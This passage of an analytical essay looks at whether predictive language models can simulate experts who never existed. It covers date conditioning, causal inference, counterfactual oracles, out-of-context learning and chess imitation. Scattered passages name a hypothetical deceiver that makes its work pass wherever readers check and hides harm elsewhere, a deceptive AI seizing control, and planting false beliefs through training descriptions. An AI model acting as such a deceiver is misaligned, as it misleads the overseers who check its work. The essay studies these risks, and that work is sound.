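But the predictor has never seen a document from after 2015. Every text in its archive with a later date is something like a forecast, a story or a misprint. A paper labelled 2040 could therefore have somehow reached the predictor from 2040, or someone in the archive's own period could have written it and given it a false date. On the second explanation, the predictor describes a world much as it was in 2015, except that the paper exists.

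*Conditioning Predictive Models* guesses that the models of its time mostly did this. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when the prompt set a future date. One version often judged newspaper articles fake when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The test was rough. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again for 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

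Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured a model's current year by asking the model for it and, separately, by giving it a phrase such as "In 2030 there" and checking whether the next verb was in the past tense or in the present or future. By the second measure, the current year of 13 models was on average within ten months of the end of their training data.

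When the researchers then specified a different year in the prompt, the models' stated year matched it for 94.6% of 351 target years, but their verb tenses matched it for only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates moved the tenses to the target year in one of eight models. A model can therefore output 2040 as the current year while still using tenses that fit the period of its training data. The 13 models had at most 20 billion parameters, and much larger ones might be more consistent.

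Writing for a past date is easier. In *Chronologic*, text that the recent model Kimi K3 wrote for a given date was off by about 7 years, compared with 84 for the older Qwen 2.5 72B. But models can learn from surviving samples of writing from the past. A 2021 study by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, cited in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found that predictions get worse for text from after a model's training period, and that using a larger model does not by itself fix this.

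Whether a predictor can model a future expert depends heavily on how it represents its camera, the process that collects its data. If collection ends for good in 2015, the data can't include a paper from 2040. It could if collection continues, which is realistic because developers often train a model further on newer text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests encouraging the model to represent collection as continuing by training it on documents in order of date, so that it always predicts later ones. But most of the gaps would be short, and a model that has learned to predict the next month may not be able to predict the next 25 years.

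An altered present has its own problems. If nobody alive could prove the theorem, the most likely prediction is a paper that fails to prove it, much like GPT-3.5's essay about why there was no single solution. If the opening pages rule out failure, the predictor has to assume that something improbable has happened. This may just be faster progress in this branch of mathematics, but it may also be something the user would not want the predictor to assume.

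### Who could have written the opening pages

The predictor in the archive example therefore has several explanations to choose from. For each one, the table gives a plausible continuation and an observation that would make that explanation less probable.

| Source of the pages | How the paper would probably continue | What would count against this source |
|---|---|---|
| An exceptional human in 2015 | A full proof in the style of the time, perhaps with small gaps or a mistake | Fifty more papers of the same quality from the same author that week |
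| A human at a later date | A full proof that relies on results and terms missing from the archive | Replies to the paper by mathematicians known to have died by 2016 |
| An honest machine | A full proof, possibly with long stretches of routine cases | Years of handwritten drafts with wrong turns |
| Fiction or a hoax | Text that looks like a proof but skips the hard step | A proof-checking program accepts the whole argument |
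| A test prompt | More instructions, another problem, or nothing | Detailed records of publication that would be hard to invent |
| A deceiver | A proof that holds wherever readers will check it, with something false or harmful elsewhere | A long record of honesty when lying would have paid and nobody would have noticed |

The balance between the first three depends on when the reader thinks the work appeared. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of chess. An exceptionally strong game from 1990 was almost certainly played by humans, but a strong enough game from 2022 must have come from a machine. Once machines are good enough, asking for better work can therefore shift the prediction from human authors to machines.

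Fiction is the easiest to deal with, because the user can add more observations. A textbook that claims to solve a famous problem might be an April Fools' joke, but that is less likely if it is still online in May and specialists have published detailed reviews of it.

Test prompts are harder to exclude because the user really is showing the predictor a text to see what it will write. The archive may contain few prompts for language models, but it surely contains exam questions. A user who doesn't have the proof will also find it hard to fake the start of one, since some things are much easier to check than to make. For instance, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 617-digit number by multiplying them, but finding those factors is extremely hard. *Conditioning Predictive Models* doubts that users can hide such signs reliably. It puts more hope in models that recognise a prompt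 and still predict what would follow if the text were real, but it is unsure whether training will produce them.

The predictor's own output is also evidence about the author. To write a long proof, it conditions on the opening pages and everything it has written so far, so a clumsy step on page four makes a brilliant author less probable on page five. Another early trial may show this effect. A GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When the author line came at the start instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. The model's own prose may have changed its prediction, or such a line may be more common at the end of machine-written articles. OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to mention AI.

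Further observations are least helpful for ruling out a deceiver, because the deceiver may have arranged them. A respected colleague's endorsement is strong evidence against a hoax, but almost none against a hoax whose author can convince the colleague.

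## Does conditioning answer the counterfactual question that was meant?

When a predictor conditions on the opening pages of the paper, the worlds it infers may differ from the real 2015 in several ways at once. For example, mathematics may have advanced faster, or a machine may have done the work. The user probably wanted only to add one honest expert to 2015 as it was and see what the expert writes.

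In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual concerns how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is generally false.

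Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show how a structural causal model answers all three. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with certain probabilities. It also has functions that compute each of the other variables from the background and from one another. In one of their examples, the background is a roll of two dice, and the model computes their sum and difference.

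To answer a question about association, one runs the functions for every possible roll and adds up the probabilities of the rolls that match. The difference is zero in six of the 36 rolls. If an observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is certainly zero. For an intervention, one replaces the function for a variable with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. Pearl writes this with the word "do". Suppose that someone records the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The record is then no evidence about the dice, and the difference is zero as often as before:

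P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1

P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6

To evaluate a counterfactual, one first keeps only the background values that fit what happened, then makes the change and runs the functions again. If the sum of two dice was 7 and the difference was 5, the first die showed a six and the second a one. If someone had recorded the sum as 2 instead, the difference would still have been 5.

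### An expert who comes with funding

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a question about experts. Of 1,000 research projects, 500 have funding. Experts join 80% of the funded projects and 10% of the others. Projects with an expert succeed 90% of the time if they have funding and 50% if they don't.

Conditioning on an expert means looking only at the projects that have one. Experts join 400 funded projects, of which 360 succeed, and 50 unfunded projects, of which 25 succeed. That makes 385 successes in 450 projects:

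P(success | expert) = 385 / 450 ≈ 86%

Now suppose that someone assigns an expert to every project, whether or not it has funding. Of the funded projects, 450 succeed, and of the unfunded ones, 250:

P(success | do(expert)) = 700 / 1,000 = 70%

The difference arises because an expert's presence is evidence of funding. An expert is eight times as likely to join a funded project as an unfunded one, so seeing an expert provides three bits of evidence and raises the probability of funding from 50% to 89%. Assigning experts to everyone provides no such evidence.

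A predictor could still get 70% from records of ordinary projects by finding the success rate with an expert separately for funded and unfunded projects, then averaging the two, weighting each rate by that group's share of all projects. But this works only because funding is the only thing in the example that affects both whether an expert joins and whether the project succeeds, and because the records show which projects were funded. If a mathematician can prove the new theorem, the date may also be later, or the mathematician may have better colleagues or powerful software. The user would have to think of each of these possibilities and rule it out in the prompt.

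Conditioning and intervention can give opposite answers about whether a treatment helps. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and makes everyone else worse off. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. In the same model, the counterfactual probability that a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it is about 2%.

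A predictor can also confuse the two kinds of question when it conditions on its own words. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) finds that systems that act by predicting what should come next can wrongly treat their own actions as evidence about the task. Suppose that a predictor writes, in the middle of a proof, that a computer has checked a certain case. Mathematicians who wrote this in the archive had usually run the check, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to the case holding. This is reasonable for forecasting how such a paper would continue, but it is no reason to believe that the case holds, because nobody has run the check. *Shaking the foundations* proposes treating each output as an intervention once the system has produced it, which requires a causal model of the situation.

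### Two models that agree on every experiment

Someone could confirm the 70% figure by assigning experts to projects at random, but for some counterfactual questions, no experiment would be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a treatment, and two quite different models fit this result.

| Model | Share of patients | With the treatment | Without the treatment |
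|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment does nothing | Half | Recover | Recover |
| | Half | Die | Die |
| The treatment decides every case | Half | Recover | Die |
| | Half | Die | Recover |

Both models predict the same result for every possible trial. Suppose a patient had the treatment and died. If the treatment does nothing, the patient would have died anyway, but if the treatment decides every case, the patient would have survived without it. A trial can't show which is true, because nobody can see both outcomes for the same patient. Similarly, experiments could show how often projects succeed with and without an expert, but not whether an expert would have rescued a particular project that failed.

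Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that this situation is normal. For almost every structural causal model, complete information about observations leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete information about interventions leaves some counterfactuals open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on, because its response involves no chance. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds that the step from observation to intervention has no exceptions.

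Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it needs assumptions as well as data, like the assumption about funding. A language model's training text can help with these, because it includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of how things work. Theorems also show that agents which adapt to enough different conditions must have learned a causal model. But more text of the same kind can't distinguish two causal models that give every observation the same probability, just as observing more behaviour can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner.

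### One number where the data allow a range

*World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* argues that world models must be able to simulate alternative realities to cope with unfamiliar situations. But when the data are consistent with several answers to a counterfactual question, a single simulation shows only one of them.

In *WorldKernel*, Rovai (2026) tested how a language model answers such a question. In the first test, 50% of people recover without a treatment and 70% recover with it. The question is what share of those who recovered with the treatment would not have recovered without it. If the treatment harms no one, 50 of every 70 would have recovered anyway, so the share is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If each person's two outcomes are independent, the share is 50%. If everyone who would have stayed ill without the treatment recovers with it, the share reaches its maximum of 71%.

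Rovai gave Claude the full tables of observations and experiments and asked the question five times, and Claude answered 40% each time. The data are consistent with any figure between 29% and 71% and give no reason to prefer 40%. Rovai describes 40% as the answer for independent outcomes, but independent outcomes would give 50%.

The main test used 300 randomly generated causal models. On 28% of them, the language model gave a figure that no causal model consistent with the data could produce. Its average error was 23 percentage points. A simple statistical method that always assumed independent outcomes stayed within the possible range but was wrong by 18 points on average. Rovai also used this method on another 300 models, in which a treatment works partly through an intermediate step, to estimate the effect that bypasses that step. The method got the direction of the effect wrong 27% of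 the time. In one case of this type, the experiments were compatible with anything from a 38-point fall in the chance of a good outcome to a 19-point rise.

Rovai concludes that prediction cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, but the results don't support a claim that strong. They come from one language model, and its impossible answers look like calculation mistakes, since the limits of the range follow from the two recovery rates. A predictor asked for a single number will also usually give one. It could instead consider several causal models and report what each implies, even though no amount of data would change their relative odds. Rovai's own method reports a range that contained the truth every time. This was guaranteed, because the range includes every value that fits the data.

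A range is still the better answer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends giving bounds, or showing how the answer depends on the assumed causal structure, whenever the conditions for a definite answer can't be verified. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a simulation can be coherent but causally wrong, especially when the imagined action is very unlike those in the data. So a coherent continuation of the proof is weak evidence that a real expert would have written it.

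### When people act on the answer

In the funding example, it made no difference whether anyone read the prediction, but often people's reactions to a prediction change the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a system that forecasts a share price for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks a system how likely her company is to succeed, and investors who also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would be accurate if the system announced it, and so would a forecast of 90%. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast the system announces, and whatever does will also affect whether the company succeeds.

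Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle to avoid this problem. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Usually people read its answer, and the oracle gets no score for it. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. Only the hidden answers count, so the oracle does best by giving

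answer = expected outcome, given that nobody reads the answer

Whether an answer is hidden depends only on chance, so the fact that it is hidden is no evidence about the rest of the world. Conditioning on that fact therefore gives the same result as intervening to hide the answer. Doctors assign treatments at random in trials for the same reason.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because it would have raised the profit to 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, as intended.

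*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The oracle is scored only in the copy where nobody reads the answer, so it can't raise its score by influencing the other copy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

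Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, because the person who asked does read the answer. The alternative is to report a range, chosen by a rule that leaves the system no discretion. For the company above, the range would run from 6, the profit with no forecast, to 10.5. This assumes that publishing a range moves the profit no further than publishing some single number within it would. Bengio and colleagues' predictor instead treats a published prediction as an intervention.

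### Why would nobody read it?

A user might try to get the same effect from a text predictor by describing a world in which nobody reads its answer. But people who build a powerful predictor nearly always read what it writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that in a world where they don't, something strange has probably happened, and perhaps a deceptive AI system has already taken control.

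The paper suggests that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator gives a certain result, and that the user then condition on that result. This makes an unread answer less strange, but the user can condition only on a report of the result, and someone may have tampered with the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untouched generator leaves one answer in 1,000 unread, and that there is one chance in 10,000 that someone has rigged it to leave every answer unread. When an answer goes unread, the probability of tampering rises from 0.01% to about 9%. If an untouched generator left only one answer in a million unread, the probability would rise to 99%. Leaving answers unread more often makes each unread answer less suspicious, but it gives people fewer answers to read.

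Even if people ignore one system's answer, another system may predict what that answer would have been, and people may act on the second system's output. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's answer may then take the second's influence into account. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that the user probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. An archive that ends in 2015 should make such a world easier to describe.

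### An expert of a kind that has never existed

The counterfactual oracle also needs outcomes to score its answers against. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. An expert who doesn't exist will never write the paper, so there would be nothing to compare the hidden answer with.

Suppose the question in the funding example is about a new kind of expert who has never joined a project. Counting the successes among projects with such an expert gives zero out of zero, which is undefined. A predictor that gives unseen agents some prior probability can still produce a figure, but the figure depends on the prior. An intervention doesn't require that such an expert has ever joined a project, but it does require the success rates with one, both with and without funding. No past project supplies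 those rates, so the records are consistent with any answer from 0% to 100%.

It is also unclear what the intervention would change. People can assign an existing expert to a project and leave the rest of the world much as it was, but a mathematician far beyond anyone working in 2015 must have come from somewhere. If the expert had exceptional teachers, those teachers might have published too. If the expert is a machine, somebody built it and may have built others. "Keep everything else the same" doesn't settle which of these histories to use, and each could lead to a different paper. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that counterfactual models should avoid actions that are impossible or outside the training distribution, which might exclude the request.

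Assumptions can narrow the range. If the new kind of expert would be at least as useful as an ordinary one on every project, assigning a new expert to each project would give a success rate of at least 70%. But this assumes something about the new experts' goals as well as their abilities, since experts who wanted the projects to fail could push the rate well below 70%.

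## What have trained models inferred about agents absent from their data?

Researchers can't check a prediction about an expert who never existed, because there is no work to compare it with, but they can withhold a real agent or fact from a model's training data and check what the model infers about it. What the result means depends on whether the remaining data contain a full description of the missing agent, scattered hints, or nothing about it.

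### A chatbot described but never shown

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots with simple tasks. Pangolin, for instance, replies in German, Albatross answers every question incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on descriptions of all seven without any examples of their replies, and then asked it to respond as each of them. The model was able to imitate Pangolin.

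Berglund and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. It then performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before, a difference they attribute to noise in their automatic scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, still without examples, the score rose to 17%. Even small models learned to recall what each chatbot does, but acting on the description was harder, and larger models were better at it.

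Combining two descriptions was harder still. In one version, the prompt referred to a chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it, so the model had to connect a document about Pangolin's maker with a separate one about Pangolin's language. The best score was 9%.

Berglund and colleagues also trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews in response to a prompt that named Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 for a positive tone, plus a bonus of 10 for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models that had already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon began earning the bonus, and after 500 steps they wrote in German 88% of the time. Control models, which had the same earlier training without those descriptions, never earned it. A description of an agent can therefore change what a model later learns, even if the model has never seen the agent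 act.

These models had to infer little, because the text described what each chatbot does. GPT-3 was also already familiar with tasks such as replying in German from its original training, and Berglund and colleagues note that an unfamiliar task would be a tougher test. The descriptions worked even though no such chatbots existed, so researchers can use the same method to plant false beliefs.

### A city hidden behind a number

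*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave random numbers to the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, then trained GPT-3.5 to predict how far each numbered city is from known ones. The data contain only indirect evidence of which city each number stands for. In one example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and the circles from several such distances meet at only one place.

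The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby city would have made the answer obvious. They also added random errors to the distances so the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

After training on about 5,000 examples per city, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer, assigning an average probability of 57% to the right food in a list whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The baseline was how often the models gave the same answers when asked about a different numbered city, so a model that answered "Paris" to everything would have scored no better than the baseline.

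The hints had to come through training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers instead put up to 200 hints in the prompt and didn't let the model reason in writing. GPT-4 did better, and a newer model could presumably work out the position by writing out its reasoning. The difference matters for the archive that ends in 2015, because the opening pages of the new paper are in the prompt, while everything the predictor has learned about mathematicians came through training.

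A related task shows that models can combine many pieces of weak evidence. Researchers trained each model on flips of a coin that lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. One flip gives on average only about 0.04 bits of evidence about which coin it is, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not good at stating the exact probability, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to the answer 80%. The researchers could use these weights to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

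In the cities task, the label "City 50337" shows that there is something to identify, but another task had no such label. Each example showed three pairs of numbers that followed one of two hidden rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and nothing in the data mentioned that there were two rules. The models later picked the correct pair of rules from a list more often than the baseline, but still scored poorly. This task is closer to inferring an unnamed author, because the model has to work out that there are different sources as well as what each one does.

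None of these results required a model to infer a new kind of thing. GPT-3.5's original data contained a great deal about Paris, and the model only had to learn that an unfamiliar number stood for it. The model that learned archaic bird names and then gave 38 as the number of US states may have inferred an author in a similar way. The names suggested a nineteenth-century writer, and its original data included many such writers.

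The researchers also trained models on rules with large constants, such as "add 883", which came a little closer to being new. The model had encountered addition before, but perhaps not that exact rule, so it had to fill in a new number in a familiar form. A predictor would have to do the same for a chess player stronger than any on record.

### Old models and later events

A model with an early cutoff offers a harder test, because later inventors and politicians are missing from its data, apart from leaks. Levine and colleagues' pre-1931 model, talkie, predicted little of what came later. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war, despite the leaks in its data, and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

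These answers may not even be forecasts from 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that the model is not reliably set in that year. When a user asks who the president of the United States is, it may name Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930, or it may name "Mr. Buchanan" and add that Mr. Lincoln will probably succeed him, which would make the year about 1860. Steamships and penny novels would fit either date. A poor forecast could therefore mean that the model cannot infer later developments, or only that it is predicting an author from 70 years earlier than the user intended.

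Surprise at later events is easier to measure than the quality of such answers, but it is also hard to interpret. After 1930, talkie's surprise rises and later levels off, as one might expect if later events involve people and inventions that the model can't predict. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found a similar rise in models without the relevant cutoff.

The paper tested models on year-by-year histories in Classical Chinese that run from before 1840, its main model's cutoff, to well after it. General-purpose models scored between 0.99 and 1.01 on its measure of the rise, which means they predicted later years about as well as earlier ones. Models of older text scored between 1.09 and 1.20, whether or not their data ended in 1840. One that scored 1.09 had even been trained on a collection that contained the test text.

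*Lüshi-1840* concludes that the measure tracks how much text about a given year a model trained on. People go on writing about an event for years after it happens, which would also explain why Luo and colleagues found that surprise starts rising shortly before a model's cutoff. More surprise after a cutoff therefore suggests that the later text is missing from the training data, but it doesn't show how well the model can infer what that text would have contained.

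Levine and colleagues also asked directly for something new by giving models trained on pre-1931 text a programming test in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few example programs. Nobody wrote software for digital computers before 1931, so programmers are a good example of a kind of agent absent from the training data.

With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some problems, but far fewer than models of the same design trained on web pages. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying this program and changing a plus to a minus.

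Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood the idea of an inverse. It may have, but people wrote about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, and the prompt included the Python. The model usefully combined an old idea with a new notation, but it didn't need to infer what programmers know or how they work. Scores are slowly improving as the models get larger.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, asking whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Neither Levine nor Luo and their colleagues report a model that has passed it. Luo and colleagues point out that the training data would have to be free of leaks from after the cutoff, because a single later textbook could give away the answer. The model would also have to be much better. If a model that recalls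 only a fifth of the events before its cutoff failed the test, we would learn little about whether a stronger one could succeed.

The agent in this test would be partly present in the data. A complete archive up to 1911 would include Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity and half a century of astronomers' discussions of Mercury's orbit, so the model would have much of the evidence it needed to anticipate Einstein's later work. The main difficulty would be choosing new starting assumptions about space and gravity, since a model given those assumptions would only have to work out their consequences. Success would show that a predictor can go well beyond what the authors in its data had worked out, but not that it can infer a new kind of author.

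A family of models with different training cutoffs could make the test more informative. Luo and colleagues describe one such family, Ranke-4B, which a team of economic historians trained with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could ask each model for the same discovery and see how much of the preceding work the training data must include before a model can produce the rest.

Scientific advances made after a model's training cutoff provide a similar test. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models from before the summer of 2026 on such advances. They were fairly good at identifying a plausible mechanism behind an advance, but much worse at predicting whether it would happen, when, and in what form. GPT-5.4 did best on mechanisms, but scored only 5.04 out of 10 when it had to design the solution itself.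 Newer models may do better, but if the pattern persists, a predictor could have a good idea of how someone might prove the theorem in the archive example and a poor estimate of whether anyone would have proved it by 2040. That estimate affects how much weight the predictor gives to a future human author.

### Better chess than anyone in the data

Researchers can use chess ratings to measure whether a model plays better than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 for three separate models. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

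Such a model's playing strength depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts a player would. Lowering the temperature makes it choose the most probable moves more often, and near zero it almost always picks its top prediction.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its players at a temperature of 1, if every player faces the same positions and contributes equally to the data. The imitator's probability for each move is the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs:

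result of imitator = (result of player 1 + ... + result of player k) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. At a low temperature, the imitator instead plays the move with the most support among the players, which amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has one good move and four bad ones. Each player plays the good move 40% of the time and each of the bad moves 15% of the time. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also plays the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero it plays the good move every time, because 40% is more than 15%. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote, so it helps only when the players' errors vary. If they all tend towards the same mistake, and make it 60% of the time, the model makes that mistake every time and plays worse than any of them.

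Players can also have different strengths. Suppose two players each play perfectly in a different half of all positions and choose at random among ten moves in the other half. In any position, the specialist puts all the probability on the best move and the other player puts 10% on it, so the best move averages 55% and each of the others averages 5%. The vote therefore picks the best move in every position, which neither player could do alone.

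In the experiment, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. With the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the best move, according to the chess program Stockfish, 30% of the time instead of 23%.

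The third model did not get above its cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked variety. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a careless player rated 2000. Zhang and colleagues also found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions seldom repeat.

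The models therefore did not need to infer a stronger player, because a vote among weaker players is enough to explain the result. They also had no information about ratings, so nobody could have asked them to play like someone rated 1800. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

A predictor trained on the archive could therefore write a more careful paper than any author in the archive, by leaving out their individual slips. But the vote can't supply an idea that the proof needs if no author in the archive has it. The vote also preserves any habit that the authors share, such as not publishing failed attempts.

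### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham identifies five advantages for an imitator, including averaging away errors. He also separates four standards for calling an AI superhuman, from weak to super-strong. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ.

A hydrologist and an entomologist each answer one question about water and one about insects. On the water question, the hydrologist's answer is 2 too high and the entomologist's is 10 too low. On the insect question, the hydrologist's answer is 6 too low and the entomologist's is 2 too high. Cunningham squares each error before averaging over the questions, so that large errors count for more.

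| Standard | What the imitator has to match | Squared error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average error of the individual people | 36 |
| Medium | The error of the people's average answer | 10 |
| Strong | The error of the best individual | 20 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever does best on each question | 4 |

An imitator that always gives the average answer has an error of 10, which is lower than either person's. But people tend to write about what they know, so an imitator of published text would often answer the water question like a hydrologist and the insect question like an entomologist. Its error would then be 4, which equals the super-strong standard. To do better, it has to get something from the data that neither person could supply, and Cunningham suggests three ways it might.

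Interpolation is one way a prediction can be more accurate than every individual it draws on. Suppose the questions are about the height of the ground along a line across a country, and one person knows the west while another knows the east. A smooth curve through both people's answers may be more accurate in the middle than either person, but this depends on the ground there being as smooth as the curve.

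An imitator may also start from better assumptions than the people it imitates. If its data include many records of where planets appeared in the sky, it could learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that the wording of the prompt would then matter. If the prompt is "Where will Venus be on June 16?", the imitator should repeat the astronomers' mistakes, because a person would write the answer. If the prompt is instead the start of a record, "On June 16 Venus was observed to be", the imitator should continue with its own, more accurate prediction.

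This example was hypothetical, but it suggests a way to get better answers without inferring a better expert. A user could ask the predictor what someone will observe instead of what they will say about it. In the archive example, the user could ask for the output of a proof-checking program, although the predictor would still have to find a proof before it could predict that the program would accept it.

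The last advantage is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. For example, many people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. A developer can train one model to predict people's judgments and then train another to write summaries that people would rate highly. Cunningham cites a 2022 study in which people preferred such summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but adds that the human writers may have been aiming at something different.

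Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues more generally that a system trained to predict human text need not stop improving at the human level, because predicting what someone writes can take more ability than writing it. For example, a person can use a computer to quickly multiply two large prime numbers, then publish the product followed by the primes. A predictor reads the product first, so to predict the primes with confidence it would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. Similarly, a writer can spend an hour on a verse that the predictor has to predict word by word.

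Critics answer that the argument concerns what training rewards, which may be very different from what a system learns. A real predictor will spread its probability over many possible digits, and incur the resulting loss, instead of learning to factor enormous numbers. Some also object that predicting everything a person is about to see and hear has no upper limit of difficulty either, yet human ability is limited.

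These replies are convincing against the claim that predictors will become superhuman, but they don't refute the narrower point that a predictor as capable as the people who wrote its training data can still improve its score by becoming more capable than they are. That extra ability doesn't necessarily appear in what it writes. If the most probable author of a text is an ordinary mathematician, a brilliant predictor should produce ordinary mathematics with the mistakes that mathematician would make.

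### What reinforcement learning and search add

In 2023, Cunningham could not think of a clear question that a language model could answer accurately but no person could. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But the superhuman results of 2025 and 2026 do not show what imitation alone can achieve, because they also depend on reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) and search (trying many possibilities and keeping the promising ones).

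Chess shows the difference these methods make. Zhang and colleagues' imitators reached a rating of about 1500, while Stockfish was rated 1552 at the easiest of the three settings they played against. At full strength, Stockfish, which relies on searching through possible moves, plays far better than any human. AlphaZero reached a similar level by playing against itself, without imitating human games.

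These methods add information that isn't in the authors' text. A win in chess shows that a plan worked, even if no human has ever tried it. A proof checker does the same for mathematics. A system with one could attempt the theorem in the archive example thousands of times and keep a proof that passes. This would show that the system can prove the theorem, but not that it had inferred an author who could, or that it could predict what else that author would write.

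### New agents from known parts

A model may construct an agent largely from familiar parts and still have inferred it. Neptune was a planet like the others, but inferring its existence led to a correct prediction about something outside the data.

The numbered cities experiment is the clearest success of these by this standard, since its models gave correct answers about food after training only on distances. However, the models inferred a familiar city, not an agent. In the chatbot experiment, the model had a description to follow, and a vote was enough to explain the chess result.

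A modified version of the chess experiment could test more directly whether a model can infer an unseen agent. Researchers could label each game with the players' ratings, train a model only on games below 1500, and prompt it to generate a game between players rated 1800. They could then compare its moves with those of real players at that level. A model that only takes a majority vote over weaker players' moves might play well, but nothing would lead it to make the mistakes typical of 1800-rated players. A model that had inferred such players from the trend in the data should reproduce their mistakes as well as their good moves.

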